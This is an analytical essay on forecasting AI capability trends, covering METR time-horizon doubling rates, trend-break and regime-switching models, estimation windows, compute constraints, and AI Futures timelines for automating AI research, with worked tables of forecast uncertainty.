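The fitted base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off, so results from before the summer cannot distinguish the two.

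After its inflection point, the reasoning component can at most double. An exponential trend at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days would complete that doubling by mid-October 2026. METR's older tasks are too short to distinguish well between a plateau and continued exponential growth, but the evidence since the summer is against a plateau. The models that Anthropic trained between July and October raised the estimate of its acceleration, and METR's longer tasks showed some capabilities still growing exponentially in November.

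The mechanism behind the prediction is more plausible than its date. If progress comes from a series of technologies that each level off, it can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for several logistic curves multiplied together. In their proof, however, all the components grow from the start, so growth on a logarithmic scale slows each time one levels off, whereas the measured trend sped up in 2024. Their fitted model can reproduce the speedup because it includes a contribution from reasoning only for AI systems trained to reason, which amounts to adding a new technology partway through. AI's contribution to research could be another such addition.

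*METR Time Horizons* forecast a milder slowdown. It estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Laboratories had been raising the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep rising quickly once it is large. Language models had a similar one-off gain when their training compute caught up with that of the largest AI systems. By October 2026, progress at Anthropic had instead sped up, but the forecast allows for a slowdown as late as 2027.

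### Whether the scales exaggerate the acceleration

All these comparisons assume that a point at the top of a scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Lewis disputes this assumption. If benchmark scores only rank models, stretching the upper part of a scale would make steady progress look like acceleration without changing any model's rank. To explain the whole 2024 break in the ECI, stretching would have to account for nearly half of the points gained since then.

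Both main measures have errors that could exaggerate a recent acceleration. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. Models that start to solve these benchmarks may then receive capability values that are too high. The weak point of METR's scale is its estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR had measured these times for only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, according to the statistician who replied to Moss. Overestimating the times for 16-hour tasks by a factor of two relative to 1-hour tasks would explain most of the 40% acceleration in METR's series.

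Agreement between the two measures does not resolve the objection. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but we would also expect this if both scales were stretched in the same places. Testing more curves or resampling the data does not resolve it either, because every fit assumes the scale is accurate.

A better test compares two groups of models over the same part of the scale, where any stretching affects both equally. If reasoning models rose from 135 to 140 on the ECI in half the time that other models took, stretching could not explain the difference. The steeper line for reasoning models is evidence of this kind, but only over the range that both groups have covered. Reasoning models started higher and rose faster, so their recent progress lies in a range that other models have not reached.

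Evidence other than benchmark scores would also help show whether the index exaggerates progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual work does not speed up a whole company as much. METR found other internal evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders cannot use it to check the index.

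## Forecasting when the trend may change again

The formulas for lasting and fading shocks assume that the slope stays constant after the last data point. Training compute, chip sales and capability measures have all shown signs of changing pace, and any of them could do so again before the date being forecast. To allow for this, a forecaster can model the slope as changing abruptly at random times, drifting continuously or switching between a few values, or combine several scenarios. The choice has a large effect on a ten-year forecast but little effect on a two-year one.

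### Breaks at random times

In the random-break model, breaks arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, and each changes the slope by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. Daniel Kokotajlo raises this option in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development. He asks whether to treat new paradigms in AI research as "a % chance per year of changing the slope".

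Suppose a break comes u years into the forecast and changes the slope by δ. The new slope applies for the remaining h − u years, so the break moves the outcome by δ·(h − u). In a short interval du, a break occurs with probability λ·du, so that interval adds a variance of:

λ·s²·(h − u)²·du

Breaks at different times are independent, so their variances add up. Integrating over the whole lead time gives:

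Var(breaks) = ∫₀ʰ λ·s²·(h − u)² du = λ·s²·h³/3

Noise variance grows with the forecast horizon h, and slope-error variance grows with h². The variance from trend breaks grows with h³ because a longer forecast leaves more time for breaks to happen and more time for each one to move the outcome away from the old trend.

The next table adds breaks to the running example for lasting shocks (K = 0.3 OOM, six years of data). It assumes λ = 0.2, or one break every five years on average, and s = 0.3 OOM a year.

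| Lead time | Noise | Slope error | Breaks | Breaks' share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.048 | 17% | 0.54 OOM (factor of 3.4) |
| 6 years | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 55% | 1.54 OOM (factor of 35) |
| 12 years | 1.08 | 2.16 | 10.4 | 76% | 3.69 OOM (factor of 4,900) |

Trend breaks add more variance to the forecast than slope error does after 2.5 years, and more than noise does after about four. The earlier interval of ±2.0 OOM at six years left out breaks, so it would contain the outcome about 84% of the time instead of 95%. A 95% interval that allows for breaks is about ±3 OOM at six years.

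The outcomes also have heavier tails than a normal distribution. There is a 30% chance of no break in six years, in which case the old interval is right, and a small chance of several large breaks in the same direction. A forecaster can easily simulate this by drawing the dates of future breaks and a slope change for each in every run, in addition to the yearly shocks.

The slope changes have mean zero, so the model leaves the median forecast unchanged. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is more likely than an acceleration has to add that assumption separately.

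### A slope that drifts

In the **local linear trend model**, the slope never breaks but changes slightly all the time:

b_t = b_(t−1) + z_t

The yearly changes z have mean zero and standard deviation q. If the slope also drifts smoothly within each year, the added variance is q²·h³/3. This equals the variance from random breaks when q² = λ·s², which gives q ≈ 0.13 OOM a year in the running example. The two models' forecasts then have the same standard deviation but different shapes, because a drifting slope changes every year and gives normally distributed outcomes.

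If the slope will drift in future, it has presumably drifted in the past too, so older data are less informative about the current slope. The best estimate therefore gives most weight to recent changes. With frequent records, the weight on older changes halves every (ln 2)·K/q years, or about a year and a half here. As the record gets longer, the variance of the estimated slope levels off at q·K instead of falling towards zero. In the example, the standard error of the current slope is 0.20 OOM a year, compared with 0.12 if the slope had been constant for six years.

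The table above understates the forecast error because it is based on a constant slope up to the last data point. If the slope changed in the past as often as it will in future, the slope-error variance at six years rises from 0.54 to about 1.46. The standard deviation of the forecast then rises from 1.54 OOM to 1.82 OOM, and 1.82 OOM is equivalent to a factor of 65.

A Kalman filter can estimate q together with K. In a short series, however, the estimate of q is often exactly zero even when the slope drifts, and the model then reduces to a random walk with a constant slope. Comparing results across several plausible values of q is safer.

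### Switching between a few regimes

The economist James Hamilton introduced the **regime-switching model** in 1989 to describe US economic growth, which alternates between expansions and recessions. The trend's slope can take only a few values, one for each regime, and the probability of switching from one regime to another is the same in every period. The forecaster can't observe the regime directly, but the method calculates from the data how probable each one is at each date.

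Suppose training compute grows at 0.5 OOM a year in a slow regime and 0.9 in a fast one, and switches in either direction at a rate of 0.2 a year. If growth is now fast, extending the current rate gives 5.4 OOM over six years. The regime-switching forecast is about 4.7 OOM, because growth will probably spend part of that time in the slow regime. Regime switching therefore moves the forecast towards the long-run average as well as widening the interval, whereas random breaks widen the interval without moving its centre.

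The variances from the two models start out almost equal and then separate:

| Lead time | Variance from random breaks | Variance from switching between two regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 6 years | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| 12 years | 10.4 | 1.66 |

With two regimes, the slope stays between 0.5 and 0.9, and switches in opposite directions partly cancel, which narrows the forecast interval. The narrower interval is justified only if future slopes will resemble past ones. Hamilton had decades of repeated recessions to learn from, but no AI series has clearly returned to an earlier slope after leaving it.

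At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected growth in the time horizon to slow back towards its long-run rate once the boost from reinforcement learning ran out. Capability growth at Anthropic instead sped up over the following year.

### Why past breaks say little about λ and s

Suppose a forecaster accepts that a series had two breaks in 14 years. The best estimate of the break rate λ is 0.14 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.017 to 0.52. With s fixed at 0.3, breaks would add between 0.11 and 3.3 to the variance at six years. The standard deviation of the forecast could therefore be anywhere from a factor of 12 to a factor of about 130.

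The size of future breaks is even less certain. If the two slope changes had a typical size of 0.3 OOM a year, the interval for s would be 0.16 to 1.9. With a single break, the upper limit would be about 32 times the observed change. Even these intervals assume the forecaster knows how many breaks there were. But small breaks go unnoticed, and searching for break dates exaggerates the changes it finds, so breaks tend to look rarer and larger than they are.

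An s of 0.3 is roughly in line with changes in other series. Annual growth in training compute rose by about 0.46 OOM around 2010, annual growth in compute for the ten largest models fell by about 0.22 OOM around 2018, and annual growth in quarterly chip sales fell by 0.38 OOM after 2023. The assumed λ of 0.2 is harder to defend. Two breaks in 70 years of training compute would give only 0.03 a year, although the sparse early data could hide many others.

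A rule of thumb gives a value in between. AI Futures Project suggests guessing that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For a six-year-old trend, this means a 50% chance of no break in the next six years, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.12.

Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies allow a test at longer lead times. If the ratio of breaks to noise were the same as in the running example, the variance of forecast errors would be about a quarter larger than they observed at six years and nearly four times as large at twenty. The errors they observed showed no sign of cubic growth, so either permanent slope changes were rarer than in the example or later changes tended to reverse earlier ones. Their sample probably leaves out the worst breaks, but the comparison is a reason not to apply λ = 0.2 and s = 0.3 to very long forecasts.

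### How much old data to use

After a break in the trend, a forecaster can discard the older data or keep some of them. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that keeping some can give a better forecast. The older data bias the estimate because they reflect the old slope, but they also reduce its variance, and the best estimation window balances the two.

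Suppose shocks last, K is 0.3 OOM and the slope changed by d two years ago. If the forecaster averages the last w yearly changes, with w greater than two, the expected squared error of the slope is:

K²/w + [d·(w − 2)/w]²

As the window gets longer, the first term, variance, shrinks and the second, squared bias, grows. The table gives the typical error, in OOM, of a three-year forecast, including future noise.

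| Data used | No change of slope | Change of 0.2 OOM a year | Change of 0.4 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 years | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Last 4 years | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Last 8 years | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| Average of windows from 2 to 8 years | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

When the slope changed by 0.2 OOM a year, even using the eight-year window gives better forecasts than using only the two years since the break. The two-year window is better only when the change was large.

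The last row averages the slopes from seven windows. The two latest years appear in every window and the oldest in only one, so older data gets gradually less weight. Averaging is the best choice in the middle column and close to the best in the other two. It also requires no estimate of when the break happened or how large it was, which is its main advantage when the forecaster is unsure whether there was a break.

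Statisticians have also developed rules that choose the window from the data. In simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), one such rule did about as well as using all the data when nothing had changed, and cut the typical forecast error by at least 28% when there had been a break or a gradual change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a long window unless its estimate differs too much from that of a recent window. The paper's example has 500 observations with a break in the middle. In a sample that large, the averages of the two halves are precise, so a real difference between them is easy to detect.

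Six yearly changes are too few to detect a change in slope. If the slope changed by 0.2 OOM per year halfway through, the slope estimated from the last three years would differ from the one estimated from all six by 0.1 OOM per year on average. Noise alone typically produces a difference of 0.12.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports slopes for three windows, on both the original and enlarged task sets. The table lists them with the growth that each new rate implies over three years.

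| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged tasks | Three years at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 330-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 5,000-fold |

The choice of window changes the three-year forecast by a factor of about 100. The evidence that the recent pace differs from the long-run pace also depends on which set of tasks is used. On the original set, the doubling-time intervals for models since 2019 and since 2023 overlap widely. On the enlarged set, the recent doubling time is shorter, partly because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Adding models released up to April 2026 changed the slopes little. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's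 results file, shows doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts how one forecaster faced this choice in early 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. By the end of the year, the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours, the rate since 2023 about 40 hours, and the rate since 2024 more than 100. The forecaster set the median at 24 hours, a small adjustment for the faster recent trend, and judged it too low about a month later. Averaging METR's three slopes on the enlarged set with equal weights gives growth of about 430-fold over three years, close to the rate since 2023.

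### Putting weights on scenarios

A single average slope hides the disagreement between the windows. A **mixture** keeps each slope as a separate scenario and assigns it a probability. If scenario i has probability wᵢ, expected growth μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the total variance is:

Σ wᵢ·σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ·(μᵢ − μ̄)²

Here μ̄ is the weighted average of the scenarios' expected growth. The first sum is the variance within the scenarios, and the second is the variance between them. This is the law of total variance again, with scenarios in place of parameter values.

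Suppose the probability that METR's long-run rate will apply is 25%, with 50% for the rate since 2023 and 25% for the rate since 2024. The expected gains over three years under these rates are 1.68, 2.52 and 3.70 OOM. If each scenario has a noise variance of 0.27, as in the running example at three years, the variance between scenarios is 0.52, or 66% of the total. Better estimates of the noise would therefore narrow the forecast much less than evidence about which rate applies.

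New data change the weights through Bayes' rule. If the time horizon grew by 1.2 OOM in the next year and noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, the probability of the fastest scenario would rise from 25% to 48%, and that of the slowest would fall to 5%.

Scenarios can also differ in shape. A forecaster might combine a straight line, an accelerating curve and a curve with a ceiling, because past data can't show which is right. The average is then a poor summary, since it may lie between two groups of outcomes, in a range that is unlikely under every scenario. It is better to publish the whole distribution, or the interval for each scenario.

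A forecaster who uses a mixture of scenarios assumes that one of them is right and will stay right until the forecast date. The mixture adds no variance for futures outside those scenarios. If the forecaster also allows for random breaks within each scenario, the scenarios should describe only uncertainty about the current slope. Otherwise, the forecast may count some of the same uncertainty twice.

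### Breaks with known causes

Forecasters can anticipate some changes of slope because the current growth depends on something that will run out. For example, there are limits on how long a training run can last and on how much of the world's AI chips the leading laboratories can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry only while they can take compute from other users. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend on total chip production.

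Epoch AI illustrates when the trend might change with an example of two laboratories that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, growth at the frontier has to slow from fourfold towards threefold a year unless chip production speeds up.

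The starting share is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic had 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). The world total in operation was about 16 million H100 equivalents if new chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two. The five largest developers, which also include Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, together had about 6.1 million.

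The next table extends Epoch AI's calculation to these figures. It gives the time from the end of 2025 until the laboratories hold 80% of the world's compute, if their compute grows fourfold a year.

| Laboratories and starting share | World compute grows 3-fold a year | World compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 18% | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 24% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
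| Five largest developers, 38% | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

If world compute grows more slowly, the break comes sooner and is larger. Epoch AI has found that quarterly chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the installed total will approach it too.

Spending has so far risen faster than Epoch AI assumed. In May 2026, Epoch AI said capital spending by the largest cloud companies was growing by a steady 70% a year, and calculated that fourfold growth in compute would require it to more than double annually. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), five of the largest technology companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. If chips become 30% more cost-effective a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have in the past, this growth in spending is enough for computing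 power to grow about 2.8-fold. Another doubling will be harder to finance, because four of the five companies already spend more on capital than their operations bring in.

The laboratories' income also affects the date. Combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) considers whether this was a temporary burst from coding agents, like the one that followed ChatGPT, or part of a lasting trend. If the growth continues, the laboratories can afford to take over the remaining compute sooner, but their budgets may limit them before the supply of chips does if growth slows.

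Unlike a random break, an anticipated one mainly shifts the centre of a forecast. Suppose growth will fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, at a date equally likely to be anywhere from two to six years ahead. This lowers expected growth over six years by 0.41 OOM, a factor of 2.6, but adds only about 0.06 to the variance. A forecaster can include this slowdown and still use random breaks to represent unforeseen causes.

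### From slower compute to slower capability

To carry such a slowdown into a capability forecast, we need to know how strongly capability depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule from three assumptions. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and the supply of compute limits those experiments. Training and experiments each use a constant share of a laboratory's research compute. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that:

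future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

All growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This delays the forecast arrival of a one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because the higher standard takes longer to reach and more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

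They also tested whether the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with algorithms held fixed. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the authors do not consider the test decisive.

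The assumption about experiments is the most doubtful. If researchers' time also limits progress, AI that does research can speed up capability growth without any extra compute. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's contribution to research and none of it to faster growth in training compute, which is evidence that this has begun. The delays Whitfill and colleagues calculate therefore look more like an upper range than a central forecast. A slowdown in compute would still matter, because automated researchers need compute to run and to do experiments.

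### One parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures model lets several causes change the trend at once. It starts from METR's time horizon and adjusts for slower growth in compute and labour, for AI's contribution to research, and for the possibility that successive doublings get easier or harder (the "doubling difficulty growth factor"). The model projects how AI's ability to automate and speed up AI software research will grow. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a laboratory's entire programming staff.

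A simplified version shows why this parameter is so influential. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before and the first takes D months. The time needed for n doublings is:

D·(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is 1, this is simply D·n. From the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 to 125 years of human work, a level that the AI Futures group has associated with an automated coder, is about 14.3 doublings. With a first doubling of four months:

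| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to reach 125 years of work |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2.6 years |
| The same | 4.8 years |
| 10% longer | 9.8 years |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. AI Futures Project prefers this kind of curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which it equates with an infinite time horizon.

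The data barely constrain r. The time horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the first would have taken about twice as long as the final one. A trend with a constant doubling time and a single break in 2024 would look much the same over this period, but its doublings would not keep getting shorter after the break.

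Thomas Kwa writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this parameter alone can move the full model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. With Kokotajlo's settings at the end of 2025, replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Then using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the forecast back to 2030. The doubling time therefore mattered about as much as the shape of the curve.

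Revisions to the forecast show how much it depends on such choices. The December 2025 version moved the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new data. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, and Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

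Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use the time horizon. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, which passes 99% in 2032 in the median simulation. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, falling gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Every simulation starts this anticipated slowdown on the same date, so the spread of results doesn't include uncertainty about its timing. Kwa describes the remaining parameters as educated guesses. The two that matter most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

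AI Futures Project has since published its own simple model with three parameters. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2, but the evidence ranges from about 1.04 to 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Using coding uplift instead of the time horizon avoids the argument about the shape of the time-horizon trend, but it makes the starting point less certain.

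### Probabilities or separate scenarios

Nobody can estimate the chance of a future break precisely, so some analysts prefer to leave probabilities out. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios for planning, not as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners similarly prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to set triggers in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Reaching either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

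Unweighted scenarios work well when the burden of preparation is small compared with the possible harm. They are less useful when doing too much and doing too little are both harmful, as in deciding how much to spend on a power station that will be needed only if compute keeps growing at its present rate. Readers are also prone to treat unweighted scenarios as equally likely or to choose the one they like, and no outcome can show that the scenarios were badly calibrated.

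Explicit probabilities avoid these problems but can look more certain than they are. In the mixture of METR's three slopes, the chance that the time horizon grows more than 1,000-fold in three years is 32%. Changing the weights to 50%, 40% and 10%, from the slowest slope to the fastest, lowers it to 16%. The chances within the separate scenarios are 0.6%, 18% and 91%, whatever the weights.

The most informative forecast therefore gives the interval for each scenario first and the weights separately. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then replace them without redoing the statistics, and a planner can see which observations would change the weights most. In this example, a single year of growth above 1 OOM would reasonably justify revising the weights, because it is unlikely under the long-run slope and common under the fastest one.

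## From an uncertain level to an uncertain date

Many forecasts fix a level and predict when it will be reached, such as the year in which AI will complete tasks that take a person a month. The sources of error are the same as before, but converting a level into a date changes the shape of the uncertainty.

### Dividing by an uncertain slope

If D is the distance left to the threshold and b is the slope, the time to the threshold is:

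time = D/b

Suppose training compute is 2.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) below a target level and the slope is 0.7 ± 0.15 OOM a year. A four-year record would give a slope error of 0.15 OOM a year if shocks are lasting and yearly noise is 0.3 OOM.

| Slope (OOM a year) | Distance from the estimate | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +2 standard deviations | 2.1 years |
| 0.85 | +1 | 2.5 years |
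| 0.70 | 0 | 3.0 years |
| 0.55 | −1 | 3.8 years |
| 0.40 | −2 | 5.3 years |

Lowering the slope moves the date more than raising it by the same amount. A slope two standard deviations higher brings the date forward by 11 months, while one two standard deviations lower delays it by 27 months. Calculating the date involves dividing by the slope, so low slopes give the distribution of dates a long late tail.

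The tail grows quickly as the slope becomes less certain. With a slope of 0.7 ± 0.3, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 19 years. The slope also has a 1% chance of being zero or negative, in which case the trend never reaches the threshold. That possibility makes the average date meaningless, so forecasters should report the median.

The time left until the date is also the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. If the error in the doubling time were symmetric, the error in the date would be too. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends from 24 days below the estimate of 131 days to 30 days above it, so the dates it implies are only slightly skewed.

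An error in the starting level matters less than an error in the slope when the threshold is far away. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of one month of work, which they define as 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, reaching that threshold would take 4.8 years. If the true time horizon were half the measured one, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. Close to the threshold, for example with half a doubling to go, a twofold error in the level matters more than one in the doubling time.

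### The first crossing

Because of intrinsic noise, the series may reach the threshold earlier or later than its trend line does. Statisticians call the date on which a series first reaches a threshold its **first-passage time**.

If a series has lasting shocks, a run of good years can take it over the threshold early, while bad years can leave it far behind. It then needs extra time to catch up, during which further shocks can delay it again. First-passage times therefore have a late tail even if the slope is known exactly. With a slope of 0.7 OOM a year, yearly noise of 0.3 OOM and 2.1 OOM to go, the first-passage time has a mean of 3.0 years, a median of 2.9 and a standard deviation of about nine months.

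A bootstrap of the trend leaves out this variation. Each refitted line gives one crossing date, and the spread of those dates shows how uncertain the line's crossing date is. The next table compares the resulting probabilities with those for the event itself, using a slope of 0.7 ± 0.15.

| Time from now | Chance that the line has crossed (slope error only) | Chance that the series has crossed (slope error and noise) |
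|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 54% |
| 4 years | 88% | 82% |
| 5 years | 97% | 93% |
| 6 years | 99% | 97% |

Leaving out the noise hardly changes the middle of the distribution, but it understates the probability of an early crossing by a factor of ten. The 90% interval for the line's crossing is 2.2 to 4.6 years. The event would fall inside that interval only about 72% of the time, and most of the misses would be early. Including the noise widens the interval to 1.8 to 5.3 years.

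When shocks fade, the first crossing tends to come before the trend line reaches the threshold, because a single unusually strong model is enough to cross it. If models scatter around the line by 0.3 OOM and five come out each year, the median first crossing is about two months earlier than the line's crossing. With 20 models a year, it is about five months earlier, because there are more chances for an outlier.

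If the scatter is measurement error, however, the first recorded crossing may come from a model that has not actually reached the threshold. Incomplete testing can make the recorded crossing late. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, for example, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A forecast should therefore specify whether its date is when a model first reaches the threshold, when a model is first measured to have reached it, or when the trend line reaches it.

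### Giving a probability for each date

A forecast can avoid many of these problems by stating the probability that the event will have happened by each of several dates. A forecaster who already has a level forecast can calculate an approximate answer from it. If s(t) is the standard deviation of the level forecast at time t, the chance that the series is above the threshold at that time is:

Φ[(b·t − D)/s(t)]

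Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, the chance of being above the threshold is 9% at two years and 50% at three. The chances of having crossed it by then are slightly higher, 10% and 54%, because a series can cross the threshold and fall back. For more complicated models, the forecaster can simulate future paths and count how many have crossed by each date.

Probabilities by date also make scenarios easy to combine, since the combined chance of a crossing by any date is the weighted average of the scenarios' chances. If a forecaster gives 10% to a scenario with a ceiling below the threshold, the combined probability never exceeds 90%, so a central 95% interval has no end date. Averaging the scenarios' dates would not work, because that scenario has no crossing date.

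### METR's date for one-month AI

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated METR's trend in March 2025 to the date at which a model would have a 50% time horizon of 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. To see how the date depended on the data and method, they made 10,000 random changes of each of these kinds:

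- resampling the tasks;
- resampling the attempts at each task;
- resampling the models;
- changing the weights on similar tasks and the settings of the logistic fit;
- multiplying each human task time by an independent random factor.

Resampling the models covers uncertainty in the line's slope and level, and the other changes cover measurement error and choices of method. The interval therefore describes when the trend line will cross the threshold. It leaves out the chance that a model will beat the line and any error shared by all the human times. It also leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, and the paper says these last two account for most of its authors' uncertainty.

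The forecast also depended on where the extrapolation started. OpenAI's o3, the latest model in the data, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, well above the long-run line. Extrapolating from o3 with the paper's doubling time of 207 days gives December 2028, about half a year earlier than extrapolating from the line. The earlier date is the better estimate if o3's lead over the line was a lasting shock.

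The choice of data mattered more. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), fitting only the models from 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward by about 2.5 years. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in that fit because it used only seven frontier models, but the faster growth continued. The next table recalculates the date from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, using the doubling times that METR published a month earlier. The columns use METR's estimate for the model and the two ends of its interval.

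| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

The 12-hour estimate and the growth rate since 2023 give a date of June 2027, two years before the original central estimate and a year before the start of its interval. By February 2026, faster growth had covered more of the distance than the 2025 trend implied, which brings the date forward to February 2028 even at the old rate. Extending the faster rate makes the date another eight months earlier.

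All the dates in the last column have passed. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 2.1 doublings short of a 167-hour month, so at that rate the trend would reach one month in about seven months, again in mid-2027.

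A forecast is more informative when it gives probabilities by date. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, yearly noise is 0.3 OOM, and METR's three doubling times have weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, from slowest to fastest. The chance of a first crossing is then 27% by May 2027, 79% by November 2027 and 98% by November 2028. The last figure is too high, because the calculation treats the 40 hours as exact and leaves out future breaks and a possible ceiling.

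The remaining distance is uncertain because doublings differ in difficulty. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes covers 3.9 doublings, about the same number as between 12 and 167 hours. If tasks between a day and a month have a similar flat stretch, the time horizon could pass through it very quickly. A steep stretch would delay the date by an amount we can't estimate from the past trend.

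The forecast date also depends on the chosen success rate. In the 2025 data, time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50% and grew at nearly the same rate. At that rate, a fivefold gap means the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 1.3 years after the 50% horizon does, or 10 months after with a doubling time of 131 days.

### When training runs stop getting longer

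The threshold can be uncertain as well as the trend. Training runs have become longer, but beyond some length, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates when runs will reach that length.

They fitted a line to the logarithm of training time for 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Training time grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. From the pace of progress in chips and algorithms, they calculated that the longest worthwhile run was 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2). They then repeatedly drew a trend and a limit at random and recorded the date when the trend reached the limit. The median date was May 2027, and the 90% interval ran from August 2025 to September 2029.

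Most of this uncertainty comes from the limit. If training time grows 1.4-fold a year, the low end of the limit's interval brings the date forward by 12 months and the high end delays it by 18. With growth counted from mid-2025, using either end of the growth rate's interval moves the date by only four to six months. The date is sensitive to the limit because growth is slow. In a series that grew fivefold a year, the same increase in the limit would delay the crossing by less than four months.

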